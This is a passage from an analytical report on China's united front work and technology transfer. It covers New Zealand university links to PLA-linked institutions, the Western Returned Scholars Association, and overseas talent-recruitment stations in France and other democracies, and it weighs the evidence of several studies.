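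The Canterbury evidence is less direct. An aerospace engineer from Northwestern Polytechnical did postdoctoral work there on monitoring the condition of structures, a technique useful for both earthquake-damaged buildings and missiles. Several of his master's students in Xi'an later joined organisations that make nuclear weapons, missiles or other arms. But some of them studied with him before he went to Canterbury, so while their careers indicate his professional connections, they don't show that anything he learned in New Zealand reached a weapons designer.

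In 2010, a chemist at Otago received an invitation to teach undergraduates at NUDT for six months. The students changed into civilian clothes for the lectures so the setting would be less intimidating. NUDT staff then visited Otago to learn how to teach chemistry experiments. The military connection is clear, but the knowledge involved was ordinary teaching practice.

Among the companies, Pacific Aerospace comes closest to a documented transfer. BAIC, a Chinese state-owned vehicle maker with a military business, bought half of the firm in 2014. Its Chinese affiliate then based a cargo drone on the New Zealand company's P-750 XSTOL, a small plane that can use rough airstrips. In 2017 Chinese media reported that the affiliate was pitching the drone as an armed supply plane for mountainous terrain. Those reports show that the drone existed and was marketed, but not that the PLA bought it. The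 authors themselves suggested that it might fly on the Indian border. The deal was public, and New Zealand's trade minister praised it at the time.

Other company cases are less certain. Rakon, an Auckland firm, makes crystal oscillators used in telecommunications equipment and smart bombs, and it sells to Huawei and ZTE. The paper documents the commercial relationship but infers a military risk from the technology and the two customers' ties to the PLA.

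Brady and colleagues overstate New Zealand's legal obligations. They present the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of about 40 states, as obliging New Zealand not to export military or dual-use technology to non-members such as China. The arrangement has no such general ban and leaves licensing to each government. They also concede that New Zealand's laws did not fully cover know-how passed on through exchanges and doctoral supervision. Some of the links they call potential breaches may therefore have been lawful.

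### Where united front bodies appear

United front bodies are a small part of the 2020 paper and come up mainly in connection with alumni groups, a think tank and Huawei.

Xidian set up a New Zealand alumni association in 2017, at an event where Chinese diplomats were present and speakers reminded graduates of their patriotic duties. Beihang University, which does military aerospace research, launched one the same year. Brady and colleagues consider efforts to keep graduates loyal part of general united front work, and Article 37 of the Regulations supports this view. They also say such associations draw former students into helping the PLA modernise, but the speeches they report from the Xidian event were general appeals to patriotism.

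An Auckland materials scientist sat on the expert committee of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank with united front links. He had also held a distinguished professorship at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) since 2014. The professorship is a direct tie to the military, and the committee seat adds little to it. He also supported recruitment for Chinese talent programmes.

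The paper states in a single sentence that Huawei's ownership structure connects it to the UFWD. It cites a study by Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke about a trade union committee that holds nearly all of Huawei's shares. Chinese trade unions answer to a national federation that is led by the Party but separate from the UFWD.

Most of the university links began with ordinary agreements. Victoria signed a memorandum with Xidian on joint research and graduate education, and Canterbury signed one with Northwestern Polytechnical. The two governments had run a scientist exchange since 2009, and New Zealand's Marsden Fund paid for joint work between Otago and Xidian. None of these arrangements needed a united front body to bring the partners together.

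The paper does contain some evidence of Party control over visiting researchers. In 2013 Chinese state media reported that NUDT students and staff had set up Party cells while abroad. Party members overseas also had to report regularly on their political thinking. The Party exercises this control through its own organisation rather than the UFWD, as it does with Zhao, the invented returnee who is a Party member. NUDT staff are also subject to military authority.

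### The complaints and the university's review

The University of Canterbury received four formal complaints about the paper and began a review in August 2020. The university's *Academic review responding to complaints about Professor Brady's paper* (2020) describes the complainants as academic staff at Canterbury and other universities who challenged the truthfulness of the paper's claims. The university's closing statement in December instead refers to complaints from "academics and universities". A press report quoted in No Right Turn's *A contempt of Parliament?* (2020), a blog post critical of the university, also lists two universities among the complainants. According to the same report, the review panel consisted of two academics and two members of the university's council.

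The review became a dispute about academic freedom. Times Higher Education's *China influence case tests academic freedom in New Zealand* (2020) reported that, according to Brady's lawyer, the university had told her not to speak publicly about the case. The university denied gagging her and said it had postponed the review several times at her request. Hundreds of scholars signed petitions in her support. An open letter published in Optimum Publishing International's *Anne-Marie Brady faces Kangaroo Court* (2020) objected that a deputy vice-chancellor had helped spread the complaints by describing them to the press. The New Zealand Asian Studies Society (2020) asked why the university had not dealt with the criticism through open debate.

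On 11 December, the university announced that Brady and her co-authors had met their responsibilities under its academic freedom policy and the Education Act (University of Canterbury, *Conclusion of review into published article Holding a Pen in One Hand*, 2020). The committee noted the long period of research and the extensive citations, and recommended amending some phrases for clarity, which the public statement does not identify. In October, the university had said the review would test whether the paper's claims were true, but the December statement gives no verdict on individual claims. It therefore clears Brady and her co-authors of misconduct but does not settle whether each link matters as much as they say.

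### New Zealand's policy response

New Zealand began changing its policy before the 2020 paper appeared. In December 2018 the Cabinet made foreign interference a national security and intelligence priority for the first time. In 2019 officials began talks with Universities New Zealand, the universities' representative body, about research links. In May 2020 Parliament required the government to screen foreign purchases of businesses that deal in military or dual-use technology.

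Two later measures dealt more directly with knowledge transfer. In October 2020 the government widened its export controls to cover unlisted goods and know-how that armed forces, militias or police could use in weaponry. In March 2021 the Security Intelligence Service, New Zealand's domestic intelligence agency, and Universities New Zealand advised researchers on how to protect themselves from foreign interference, including attempts to obtain military and police technology.

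The export controls resemble the 2020 paper's recommendation for broader catch-all rules and a definition of military use that included policing. Brady's 2021 article records both measures and cites a 2019 ministry document for the export change, which suggests that officials were already working on it. Her research probably helped put the subject on the agenda, but the timing gives no reason to credit the 2020 paper with either measure.

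New Zealand governments avoided naming China and called their measures "country agnostic". A bill introduced in late 2024 likewise proposed offences for covert, deceptive or coercive conduct on behalf of any foreign power. An openly signed research agreement would not normally be covered by it, so export controls and the universities' own checks remain the more relevant safeguards for cases like Massey's.

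The law now also requires university councils to adopt a statement on freedom of expression and set up a complaints procedure for academic freedom. The University of Canterbury (2026) cites these requirements in the statement its council approved in March 2026. An academic in Brady's position could now formally challenge how the university handled a review.

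## The Western Returned Scholars Association

United front bodies were peripheral to most of the New Zealand research cases. The Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), by contrast, works mainly with scientists and other professionals who trained abroad. Article 18 of the Regulations calls it the Party's bridge to returnees.

### From private club to Party organisation

Returnees founded the association in Beijing in October 1913, eight years before the Communist Party was founded. Its founders and early members included the railway engineer Zhan Tianyou, the diplomat Wellington Koo and the educator Cai Yuanpei. The association describes its history in *A Brief Introduction*, a text from around 2020 on the Ocean University of China website. It says that after 1949 it sought the leadership of the Party and the new government, gave money for the Korean War, and urged Chinese scholars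 abroad to come home and help build socialism.

The association stopped work during the Cultural Revolution and resumed in 1982. It then began sending teams of overseas-trained scholars to help local economies through the Dedicators Project. In 2003 it took a second name, the Overseas-educated Scholars Association of China, which suited a membership no longer limited to people who had studied in Europe and America. Party leaders had asked it to be a bridge to students and scholars abroad, to assist in official work on them, and to be a home for them.

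The published history does not give the date when the UFWD began managing the association. Formally, the Secretariat, which runs the Central Committee's daily business, leads the association, and the UFWD manages it on the Secretariat's behalf. In a 2019 article on the UFWD's reorganisation, Joske placed the association under the UFWD bureau that handles intellectuals outside the Party and the minor parties.

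### The 2016 opinions

In 2016, the Central Committee's General Office issued opinions on strengthening the association, which are the source of its present mandate. Xinhua (2016) published the main text that August. The text defines the association as a Party-led mass organisation with a united front character, which returnees join voluntarily.

The association's first listed duties are to carry out Party policy on returnees, give them political guidance, and strengthen their confidence in China's political system. It must also practise "political absorption", which usually means giving people a place in the Party's political order through posts and consultation. It must find, train, use and manage representative persons among returnees, work that the Regulations later assigned to united front officials generally. The association must also pass on members' complaints, defend their lawful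 rights and help them start companies.

The opinions then give the association three roles: a pool of talent, a source of policy advice, and a "vital force" in informal diplomacy. As a talent pool, it is to build a database of returnees and use the people it already has to attract others. In its diplomatic role, it is to cultivate foreign embassies in China, chambers of commerce and international organisations, in line with the state's overall diplomatic plans. The association is therefore not free to run its own foreign policy, which matters for anyone who meets it as a private body.

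Local Party committees must also fund the association, find it premises and consult it before making policy on returnees. They must favour it when distributing resources, training and political appointments. The association therefore gives returnees a recognised channel to officials and the Party an organised way to reach them.

The opinions call for a Party group inside the association to act as its "leadership core". Party members therefore make the final decisions in an organisation that directs much of its work at people outside the Party.

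### Members and leaders

Around 2020 the association counted 42 local organisations, 15 chapters for particular countries and regions, and more than 220,000 individual members. A later introduction by the association, reprinted by Changsha University of Science and Technology, lists about 340,000 members and more than 1,400 organisations. Over 670 of the organisations are in universities and research institutes, so many scientists can now join at work.

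The counts of 42 and 1,400 organisations probably follow different rules. *侧记* (2026), a China News Service report on the association's national congress that June, states that the number of local organisations and group members quadrupled between 2020 and the end of 2025, whereas a rise from 42 to 1,400 would be about 33-fold. Shandong became the first province with branches at provincial, city and county level.

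Most returnees are still not members of the association. At a meeting in October 2026, it announced that 6.98 million people had returned from study abroad since the start of the reform era, according to China Youth Daily's *欧美同学会青年委员谈留学报国* (2026). On these figures, about one returnee in twenty is a member. Some 536,000 people returned in 2025 alone, more than the association's total membership. Membership may be more common among senior scientists, since the 2016 opinions call for "quality" as well as numbers.

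United front officials have a large say in who leads the association. The opinions require leaders to be politically firm, accomplished and representative, and to come from both inside and outside the state sector. Council members are to be chosen through "recommendation and selection". The presidents since 1982, from the bridge engineer Mao Yisheng to the geologist Ding Zhongli, have been eminent scientists, engineers or doctors. Chen Zhu, president from 2013 to 2021, was also a vice-chairman of the national legislature.

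The Xinghai Conservatory of Music in Guangzhou, for example, founded a branch in June 2026. *星海音乐学院欧美同学会正式成立* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reported that the organisers read out the names of the president, vice-presidents, secretary-general and council, but it mentions no vote. A deputy head of the provincial UFWD then urged the branch to keep to political guidance, and the conservatory's Party secretary made the same point. Members of the national youth committee did hold an election that October, though China Youth Daily does not explain how candidates got onto the ballot.

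Documents from Nanyang, a city in Henan province that had only about 300 returnees, show how this work is organised at city level. In a request dated 27 September 2019, the city's UFWD asked for a permanent secretariat for the local association, with six staff and full state funding, under the department's supervision. It based the secretariat's duties on the national association's charter. The first is to study and carry out Party policy. Others include organising social activities, protecting members' rights, contacting Chinese students and student groups abroad, and helping other departments recruit senior experts from overseas.

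The request probably belongs to a set of papers that The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party, obtained and wrote about in 2020. Chinascope's *European and American Alumni Associations Serve the Party* summarises that coverage and describes a list of 343 Nanyang returnees with their home addresses, employers, foreign universities and political status. The newspaper's hostility is a reason for caution, but the list fits both the headcount in the request and the 2016 instruction to build a database. It names returnees in the city, who were not necessarily members of the association. Of the 343, 129 belonged to the Party. Officials therefore tracked Party members like Zhao, the invented returnee, as well as people like Lin, who never joined.

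### Advice, recruitment and informal diplomacy

In October 2026 the association re-established eight professional committees, including ones for science and technology, education, finance and law. At the founding meeting, members discussed how to make their policy advice more useful. Gong Bing, who teaches international politics at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed standing study groups on the United States, the European Union and the Global South, with a system for responding quickly to major policy changes abroad. She reasoned that returnees know the language, institutions and workings of the countries where they studied. China News Service's *从人才库、智囊团到生力军* (2026) presents this as a suggestion made at the meeting, which the association had not adopted.

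Ma Wei, a researcher on the United States at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the same meeting that informal diplomacy and policy advice reinforce each other. In practice, a member who learns something from foreign colleagues may put it in a memo to the government. Think-tank researchers in many countries do the same after a conference, but in the WRSA's case a Party department manages the organisation that collects the advice.

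The recruitment work is mostly open and local. When the trading city of Yiwu founded a branch in September 2026, it listed attracting talent first among five aims, ahead of helping brands sell abroad (China News Service, *浙江省义乌市欧美同学会成立*, 2026). The national association runs start-up competitions, innovation centres and a scheme that takes young returnees from internships to jobs and then to founding companies. It has also opened 11 "returnee towns", business districts in cities including Changsha, Hangzhou and Jinan that focus on industries such as smart manufacturing, digital medicine and artificial intelligence. The association's clearest links to AI are through companies and jobs.

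It is hard to tell how many people these schemes bring back. Guo Yufen credits an innovation centre in Lanzhou with the return of many young people who would once have stayed away, but she heads the Gansu branch, which benefits from the centre. The career of one of her vice-presidents, Che Tuanjie, suggests other causes. Che left cancer research in the United States in 2004 to start a gene-testing company in Lanzhou. In an interview for China News Service's *甘肃欧美同学会"聚才兴陇"* (2026), he recalled that the founders knew the technology but not how to run a business, and that a state incubator was their first foundation. The association now organises talks where people like Che share contacts and advice with newer returnees.

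Some of the recruitment serves defence goals. Zhang Weihong, who leads the Shaanxi branch, works at Northwestern Polytechnical University, the weapons-research university that appeared in the New Zealand cases. At the June congress, he argued that returnees should help China overcome foreign "chokepoints" in technology, as an earlier generation helped build its nuclear bombs and first satellite. This was a public appeal to people already in China, and nothing in it suggests covert collection abroad.

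As part of its diplomatic role, the association has created forums on culture with France, trade with the United States, and science and technology with Germany. Individual members also act as go-betweens. Yuan Zhiming, director of the national biosafety laboratory in Wuhan and a vice-president of the Hubei branch, said that returnees had helped whenever his 20 years of work with French partners ran into trouble. In the same remarks, he called for the association to make China's voice heard and to export Chinese ideas. Yuan evidently saw no conflict between helping a scientific project and promoting China's image, which makes it difficult to separate the association's scientific contacts from its political ones.

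### How far the documents support Joske's claim

In *The party speaks for you*, Joske calls the WRSA "the UFWD's primary body for interacting with ethnic Chinese scholars and scientists". He adds that it runs the official association for participants in the Thousand Talents Plan.

The association's own papers support the first claim well for scientists in China. They confirm the UFWD's management, the duty to cultivate representative persons and the hundreds of campus branches. The support is weaker for ethnic Chinese scientists who have settled abroad. The 2016 opinions say core members should be returnees, and allow only "an appropriate number" of outstanding people overseas to join. The introduction from around 2020 lists 35 overseas directors and 287 ordinary ones, although it also mentions close ties with more than 100 associations of Chinese scholars abroad. A Chinese-born professor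 in Toronto would be more likely to deal with one of those associations than with the WRSA.

The same introduction lists 14 committees, none of them for Thousand Talents participants. But it also mentions services for "high-level Chinese talents overseas", which could include such a body, so the omission is not strong evidence against Joske's claim. Even if he is right, running a body for existing participants is different from selecting them.

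### The Center for China and Globalization

The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) is a Beijing think tank that grew out of the association. Its president, Wang Huiyao (Henry Wang), has served as a vice-president of the association and as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. CCG calls itself non-governmental. Brady and colleagues treated a seat on CCG's expert committee as a united front link.

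Both descriptions of CCG have some basis in its record. Much of its work has been on returnees and migration. Pekingnology's *Role of returnee students in education, technological development, and opening up* summarises the talks at a December 2023 seminar where CCG reviewed 20 years of this work. CCG has published annual reports on returnees since 2012 and has surveyed them with the recruitment sites Zhaopin and LinkedIn. It has also proposed an international organisation, modelled on the World Trade Organization, to regulate competition for talent.

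CCG has also had close ties to officials. Wang Yang, then the Party secretary of Guangdong, personally recommended its 2010 book on talent strategy, and a publisher under the human resources ministry issued its textbook on the subject. CCG says its research led directly to the creation of the National Immigration Administration, though think tanks anywhere have a motive to exaggerate such claims.

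This is good evidence of access to officials and of shared priorities, but it does not show that the UFWD tells CCG what to publish. CCG's legal status outside government also does not show that it is free to oppose the Party, since all Chinese think tanks need official tolerance to operate. A better test would be whether CCG has ever maintained a public position after the Party rejected it. Its work on returnees provides little evidence on this, because the Party shares its goals in that area.

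Speakers at its events sometimes play down the state's role. At the 2023 seminar, David Zweig, a Canadian social scientist who was then a CCG vice-president, argued that markets, family and working conditions often influence Chinese students' decisions to return more than the government does.

### Why scientists return, and why they join

Zweig calls his explanation a "shortage theory". It began with a 2003 visit to the Changchun Institute of Applied Chemistry, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers there told him that, while abroad, they had looked for fields in which China had little expertise. A scientist who mastered one would be scarce at home, and therefore valuable.

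According to Zweig, scarcity brings people back only if the government recognises the gap and offers incentives, the new workplace lets returnees use what they know, and the employer delivers the promised rewards. A 2011 survey by the Party's Organisation Department found that complicated personal relationships were a common difficulty for returnees. Other returnees were unhappy because Chinese employers had broken their promises.

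The rewards of returning have also changed. Around 2004, according to Zweig, a returnee could build a business on second-rate foreign technology because even that was new to China. By 2020 or 2021, investors and officials expected work that could compete globally. The pay advantage of a foreign degree also shrank. In 2006, people with foreign master's degrees earned nearly twice as much as those with Chinese ones, but a large survey in 2015 found that returnees with such degrees earned 19.3 per cent more than people who had not studied abroad. Some of that premium may reflect family wealth or ability rather than the degree.

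Only some Chinese students return from abroad because they are formally obliged to. *Overseas Chinese Students and Scholars in China's Drive for Innovation* (2020), by Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe, staff analysts at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes state scholarships that require two years of service in China. But it also cites a 2018 education ministry report in which about 89 per cent of Chinese students abroad paid their own way. It concludes that most Chinese students in the United States do ordinary academic work, while a minority "of undetermined size" takes part in China's system for acquiring technology.

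Zweig's contrast between government and other motives is less sharp than it looks. Officials pay for the incubators, create the fast-track jobs and decide which fields get money, so a scientist who comes back for a better laboratory may be responding to state policy without thinking of it that way. His research also concerns the decision to return, which usually comes before any decision to join the WRSA. Still, it helps explain what a returnee might want from membership, since someone who has spent ten years abroad has missed the chance to build a network at home and the WRSA supplies one.

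Cheng Mingming's experience fits this. He is an AI researcher who leads the computer science department at Nankai University, and he came back from Oxford 14 years ago to be closer to industry. He told China Youth Daily that new returnees who join the association find people with similar experiences and a common language. When Nankai needed specialists in AI, tourism and psychology for a project to commercialise research, several of those who ended up on the team were WRSA members. Cheng sits on the association's youth committee and was talking to a Party-run newspaper, so he was unlikely to complain, but the benefit he describes is practical and believable.

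The same membership also has a political side. In August 2026 Sun Zhongliang, a deputy head of Shandong's UFWD, told leaders of the provincial association to put political work first and to make their ideological guidance more effective (China News Service, *山东省欧美同学会二届九次会长会*, 2026). He was directing the organisation, but his instructions concerned the branch's general programme and most clearly bound the officers he was addressing.

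An ordinary member such as Lin might encounter it only in a speech before dinner. The opinions require individual members to accept the charter and meet the eligibility rules, but don't assign each member a quota of political tasks. A branch president, however, has passed a political check, answers to united front officials for the branch's work, and has more to lose by ignoring them. A foreign colleague who sees the WRSA on a scientist's CV should therefore first check whether the scientist holds an office in it, and at what level.

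## Overseas professional associations and talent-recruitment stations

Chinese scientists abroad are likely to encounter professional associations for ethnic Chinese engineers, doctors, programmers and other specialists in one country or industry. Members find jobs, friends and advice there, and other diasporas have similar networks, such as one for Japanese technology workers in Silicon Valley. Some of the Chinese associations also have contracts to find foreign-trained experts for governments, universities or companies in China. An organisation or person with such a contract is called a talent-recruitment station.

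### How a station works

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists* (2020), a summary of its own research, describes talent-recruitment stations as essentially contracts between parts of the Chinese government and organisations or companies abroad, so a station need not have an office. The Chinese client is most often a province, city or district.

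*Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein 2020) reprints a December 2000 contract between a Silicon Valley business association and the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office of Sichuan province. The association agreed to recommend outstanding specialists to Sichuan and suggest ways to develop the province's information industry. In return, the office promised to match the specialists with partners and business opportunities and help them benefit from official incentives.

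Stations can receive up to A$30,000 a year for running costs, plus a large bonus for each person they recruit. Some earn more from results than from fixed payments. OuiCrea, a start-up incubator in Paris run by an association of Chinese entrepreneurs, made most of its revenue from "success fees", according to *CCP-linked professional associations in France and their role in technology transfer* (Bigey, 2024). Chinese local governments paid these fees when OuiCrea brought start-ups to their contests or persuaded them to open a subsidiary or relocate. Paying for results gives a station a financial reason to recruit, whatever its leaders think of the Party.

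To find candidates, stations rely mainly on people they already know. Association leaders tend to be specialists who know what their own laboratories and competitors are working on. Some groups also build databases, such as the one of European energy experts that the France–China Energy Association advertises for Chinese authorities and companies. Associations can also receive information from China. According to Bigey, two united front bodies that deal with Chinese people overseas reportedly gave the Association of Wenzhou PhDs USA the names of doctoral students and graduates from Wenzhou so that it could sign them up.

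The approach is usually an invitation to a seminar, a start-up competition or a trip to China that includes meetings with recruiters. In September 2021, an association of Chinese aerospace specialists in France helped organise a talent conference in Chengdu with a matchmaking session. A deputy head of the provincial UFWD attended, as did the chief engineer of the provincial commission for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The programme included a discussion of how to train people for China's defence industry.

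An interested candidate applies to a national or local talent programme and signs a contract with a Chinese employer. Some recruits move to China, while others keep their foreign job and take a second, part-time post. Five Chinese ministries endorsed such arrangements in 2001, in a document that listed ways of serving the country from abroad, including doing research at a foreign workplace on behalf of a Chinese organisation.

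Entrepreneurs can instead be recruited through a competition. Alex Joske and Jeffrey Stoff describe one in "The United Front and technology transfer", a chapter in a 2021 book on China's search for foreign technology. The WRSA ran the contest, its liaison stations abroad found most of the contestants, and an association of Thousand Talents experts appraised the projects. In this case, a united front body controlled much of the process from first contact to selection.

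The recruitment of Gao, the fictional Chinese researcher at an AI laboratory in London, might begin with an email from an engineers' association about a contest in Suzhou. The email need not mention the united front, and entering the contest would normally be legal. ASPI stresses that many recruits resign, move to China and start work there without breaking any rules.

Problems with talent programmes tend to start when a researcher takes a second job. The programmes deal with individuals rather than their institutions, so a university may not know that one of its professors also works for another university. Texas A&M University found that more than 100 of its staff and visiting scholars had links to Chinese recruitment programmes, and that only five had disclosed them. Fifty-four scientists in the United States lost their jobs after the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical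 research, raised concerns about undeclared foreign money.

Bigey writes that talent plans are often implicated in economic theft and espionage, and gives the cases of Charles Lieber and Song Guozheng as examples. The court outcomes he cites do not support this. Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was sentenced for lying about his Chinese affiliations and filing false tax returns, and Song for lying on grant applications. Both men deceived their funders by hiding their ties to China, but neither was sentenced for stealing technology.

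### From the Thousand Talents Plan to Qiming

United front bodies help find people for the Thousand Talents Plan and many other talent programmes, but the UFWD does not run the main ones. In 2008 the Party's Organization Department, which manages personnel, set up the working group that oversaw the Thousand Talents Plan. China has more than 200 talent programmes, over 80 per cent of which operate below the national level.

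Joske's *Hunting the phoenix* (2020), the study that brought stations to wide attention, reports that China's talent-recruitment programmes drew in almost 60,000 overseas professionals between 2008 and 2016. The number comes from official statistics and is probably the sum of two figures that the People's Daily published in 2017: more than 6,000 recruits through the Thousand Talents Plan and more than 53,900 through local plans. Local officials had an incentive to report high numbers, and the total includes entrepreneurs as well as scientists. It also includes recruits who never dealt with a station, so it does not measure what stations achieved.

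Joske identified more than 600 stations worldwide. The United States had 146, Germany and Australia had 57 each, and Britain, Canada, Japan and France had more than 40 each. These figures include only stations whose appointments were made public, and they count each station equally whether it recruited many people or none.

Chinese authorities advertised the Thousand Talents Plan much less after American prosecutors began scrutinising it. The best-known newer scheme is the Qiming Plan, which recruits Chinese and foreign experts in critical fields such as semiconductors, sometimes for classified research. Bigey found online job notices from 2024 that mentioned defence work, with applications going through the state agency that oversees China's defence industry. Joining Qiming is therefore more sensitive for a foreign employee than entering a city's start-up contest.

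At least five new stations opened in France in 2023 and 2024, after a lull during the pandemic. In March 2024 a delegation from a high-tech zone in Wuxi held an event at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris. The Chinese embassy and an engineers' association took part. There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Yu judges that united front activity abroad continued unabated in 2025, especially in the United States, but gives no figures for recruitment. Inside China, recruitment was still a stated aim of the WRSA's new Yiwu branch in September 2026. None of the four studies counts stations opened after mid-2024, so the number operating now is uncertain.

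### What association websites reveal

Fedasiuk and Weinstein started with the associations rather than the contracts, and their final sample had 208 associations. They took most of them from the member lists of two international federations of Chinese professional associations and a list of overseas groups that work with the Haizhi Plan, a recruitment scheme of the China Association for Science and Technology. They added 50 groups with similar names that they came across while searching, and left out student and alumni associations.

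They then searched each group's "About Us" page for a set list of phrases. They counted 126 associations, or 61 per cent, as openly transferring technology to China. Of these, 102 advertised exchanges of technical information, 67 advertised bringing scientists to China, and 27 mentioned specific talent plans. Many groups fit more than one category.

The published list of phrases shows that the bar for qualifying was low. "Exchange and cooperation" counted as exchanging technical information. The ordinary word for Chinese citizens living abroad, *huaqiao*, counted as a sign of bringing scientists to China, although almost any diaspora group might use it. "State-owned enterprise" and "Belt and Road Initiative" were among the phrases for talent plans. Some of the 126 associations certainly recruit for China, but the method would also include a group that holds technical lectures and calls its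 members *huaqiao*.

The sample limits the findings too. Two of the three lists consist of groups that had joined a federation interested in bringing talent to China, and the third consists of groups already in contact with a recruitment scheme. These groups are probably more likely to mention such work than Chinese associations in general. Fedasiuk and Weinstein accept that their sample may not be representative. They also misdate two associations in France to 1901, when the groups date from 2012 and 2015. French non-profits are often called "1901 associations" after the law that governs them.

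They found that 20 of the 53 associations with websites in both Chinese and English left important material out of the English version. Nineteen of those 20 advertised technology transfer in Chinese. A Canadian group said in Chinese, but not in English, that key members had joined the Thousand Talents Plan. Neglected translations may explain some of the gaps, but a foreign university that checks only the English page could easily miss what a partner does.

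Associations that advertised technology transfer were also more likely to receive praise on the websites of the UFWD and the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office (43 per cent, against 29 per cent of the others). Officials may be rewarding the work, but it is equally possible that groups with more business in China have more to advertise and appear in more official news.

Fedasiuk and Weinstein divide associations into those that are independent, those the Party has co-opted and those Chinese authorities founded. But they could not determine which of the 208 associations act for the state or Party and which exchange technology only because scientists like to share what they know. They add that many members may not know what their association advertises.

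### The French network

Bigey looked at France in much more detail. He began with all 15 French members of the Federation of Chinese Professional Associations in Europe, an umbrella body founded in Frankfurt in 2001 whose stated purpose includes helping scholars return to China and serve it. He then added five other groups: three that run stations, one that compiles databases of experts, and one that holds recruitment events for Chinese local governments. All 20 have some link to talent recruitment, but this follows largely from how he chose them.

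The 20 associations together claim more than 10,000 members. About 6,000 belong to one association of business leaders, which Bigey rates as barely active. He rates half of the 20 as highly active. Their leaders have included current and former staff of Airbus, Thales, Renault and the computer science institute INRIA, so even a small association may have members with valuable knowledge.

Bigey found 71 stations in France, compared with the 46 Joske had reported four years earlier. Most of the 71 date from before 2020, so the higher figure reflects a closer search more than recent growth. The count is also generous, because ten of the entries in the appendix are personal titles, such as "talent ambassador" for a district, another is a letter of intent with the carmaker Dongfeng, and one Suzhou appointment appears twice under the same name.

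Local governments are the main clients. Bigey classifies 17 stations as provincial, 21 as municipal and 13 as district-level. Only nine entries in the appendix name a united front body, such as an overseas Chinese affairs office or the WRSA. The true number may be higher, because many entries give only a place, not a department. In 2014, for example, the city of Changzhou created a friendship association near Paris and made it a station. The city's "relevant departments" signed the agreement, and the head of its UFWD became the association's honorary president.

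The associations have other contacts with the united front system. From 2009 to 2017, the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office brought leaders of professional associations to China every year. In 2016 its director told them they could help upgrade the motherland's economy by introducing talent and taking part in scientific exchange. The French aerospace association wrote to a Sichuan united front body in 2018 to thank it for its "encouragement, support, guidance and help". The director's remarks and the letter are evidence that officials gave the associations general direction, but they do not show that an official chose a particular scientist or asked for a particular technology.

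Money also explains much of the associations' activity. Bigey describes three of the 20 associations as set up by entrepreneurs who saw a business opportunity in Chinese local governments' recruitment budgets. The president of another group, the France–China Young Business Leaders Association, has obtained 15 appointments for himself and the association, mostly from places around the Yangtze Delta that compete for the same start-ups. This looks more like an agency serving many clients than an organization taking orders from a single authority.

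Results are hard to check because they come from the associations themselves. The young business leaders' group claims to have helped set up more than 50 technology companies in China since 2013. An incubator association in Lyon claims to have introduced more than 400 projects, of which 56, or less than 14%, were completed.

French institutions often treated these groups as useful guides to China. Station F made OuiCrea the sole operator of its official China programme. OuiCrea's director joined Prime Minister Édouard Philippe's delegation to China in 2018, and the next year OuiCrea brokered an agreement between France's public technology-transfer agencies and a Shanghai university supervised by China's defence-industry agency. The French state has since become more careful. Its priorities for scientific cooperation with China included AI, space and advanced materials in 2019, but by 2024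 they had narrowed to subjects such as climate, biodiversity and care for the elderly. France's export controls and foreign-investment screening still don't cover the recruitment of individual scientists.

### The Nobel laureate and the weapons designer

The most prominent scientist in Bigey's study is Gérard Mourou, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on lasers. Mourou has no Chinese background, so the united front Regulations leave him out, as they do Hughes, the invented British researcher. The French and Chinese Experts Association, which worked with Mourou, mainly seeks out senior scientists who are not ethnically Chinese.

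The association's president, Claire Li, organised Mourou's visit to China in January 2020 and went with him to some of the main events. Mourou met the premier, Li Keqiang, and Peking University appointed him to a committee advising it on a national laser facility. Another member of the committee, He Xiantu, is credited with developing China's first neutron bomb and directs a physics centre that the university runs jointly with the academy responsible for China's nuclear weapons research. When the centre launched in 2017, the university said it would serve national defence.

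Li has ties to the united front system. She once sat on the executive council of the Jiangsu Overseas Exchange Association, the provincial branch of a united front body. Her own association is a recruitment station for a district of Nanjing, and in 2023 a district of Wuxi made her a talent ambassador.

The chronology weakens the case that her association brought Mourou into Chinese laser research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had elected him a member in November 2019. That year, during President Emmanuel Macron's visit to China, Peking University signed a research agreement with the French defence company Thales and with École Polytechnique, where Mourou worked. Under a contract announced in July 2020, Thales was to help develop a laser with a peak power of two petawatts (two million billion watts) that could fire once a second. Bigey himself thinks the French authorities had vetted the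 collaboration.

The association therefore helped Mourou, a Nobel laureate, deepen a relationship that larger institutions were already building. Powerful lasers have civilian and military uses, and the people Mourou served with on the committee are a fair reason for concern. Bigey is unsure whether the French partners knew how much military work their Chinese colleagues did. He does not show that Mourou passed on anything secret, or that a united front body decided what Mourou should work on. Mourou was still taking part in the project in 2024.

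### Yu's map of four democracies

Yu's study is the broadest of the four. It counts 2,294 organisations, with 967 in the United States, 575 in Canada, 405 in Britain and 347 in Germany. Most are hometown associations, student groups, business chambers and similar groups. Only 170 are professional associations, 71 of them in the United States. The data come from open sources and describe the situation in late 2023.

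Yu counts an organisation as tied to the united front system if one of its officers also holds a post in a united front body, or if the organisation has met officials from such a body or attended an event alongside them. Yu also includes "secondary" organisations, which belong to the network of a group with such a tie but may never have dealt with the system themselves. A biomedical society that shared a conference platform with an overseas Chinese affairs official could therefore appear in the same total as one that has signed a recruitment contract. Yu cautions that not all members of these groups have direct contact with the Party, and calls the network a "latent capacity" that Beijing can mobilise.

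To explain how groups join this network, Yu offers a simplified model of co-optation:

1. United front officials identify a promising organisation or leader, often on the advice of an embassy or consulate.
2. They make contact, hold meetings and invite the leaders to China.
3. Over months or years, they strengthen the relationship with visits, support, honorary titles and awards.
4. The Party's language begins to appear in the organisation's events and publications.
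5. Officials start to make requests, and ask for more if the organisation goes along.

The best example is a hometown association in San Francisco, founded in 1854, that had supported the government in Taiwan for decades. Guangdong's overseas Chinese affairs office first visited it in 2000. Board members met senior officials in China, and several accepted advisory posts. The association took down the Republic of China's flag in 2006 and raised the People's Republic's flag in 2018. This sequence fits the model well, although newer immigrants and China's growing wealth may also have shifted the association's allegiance.

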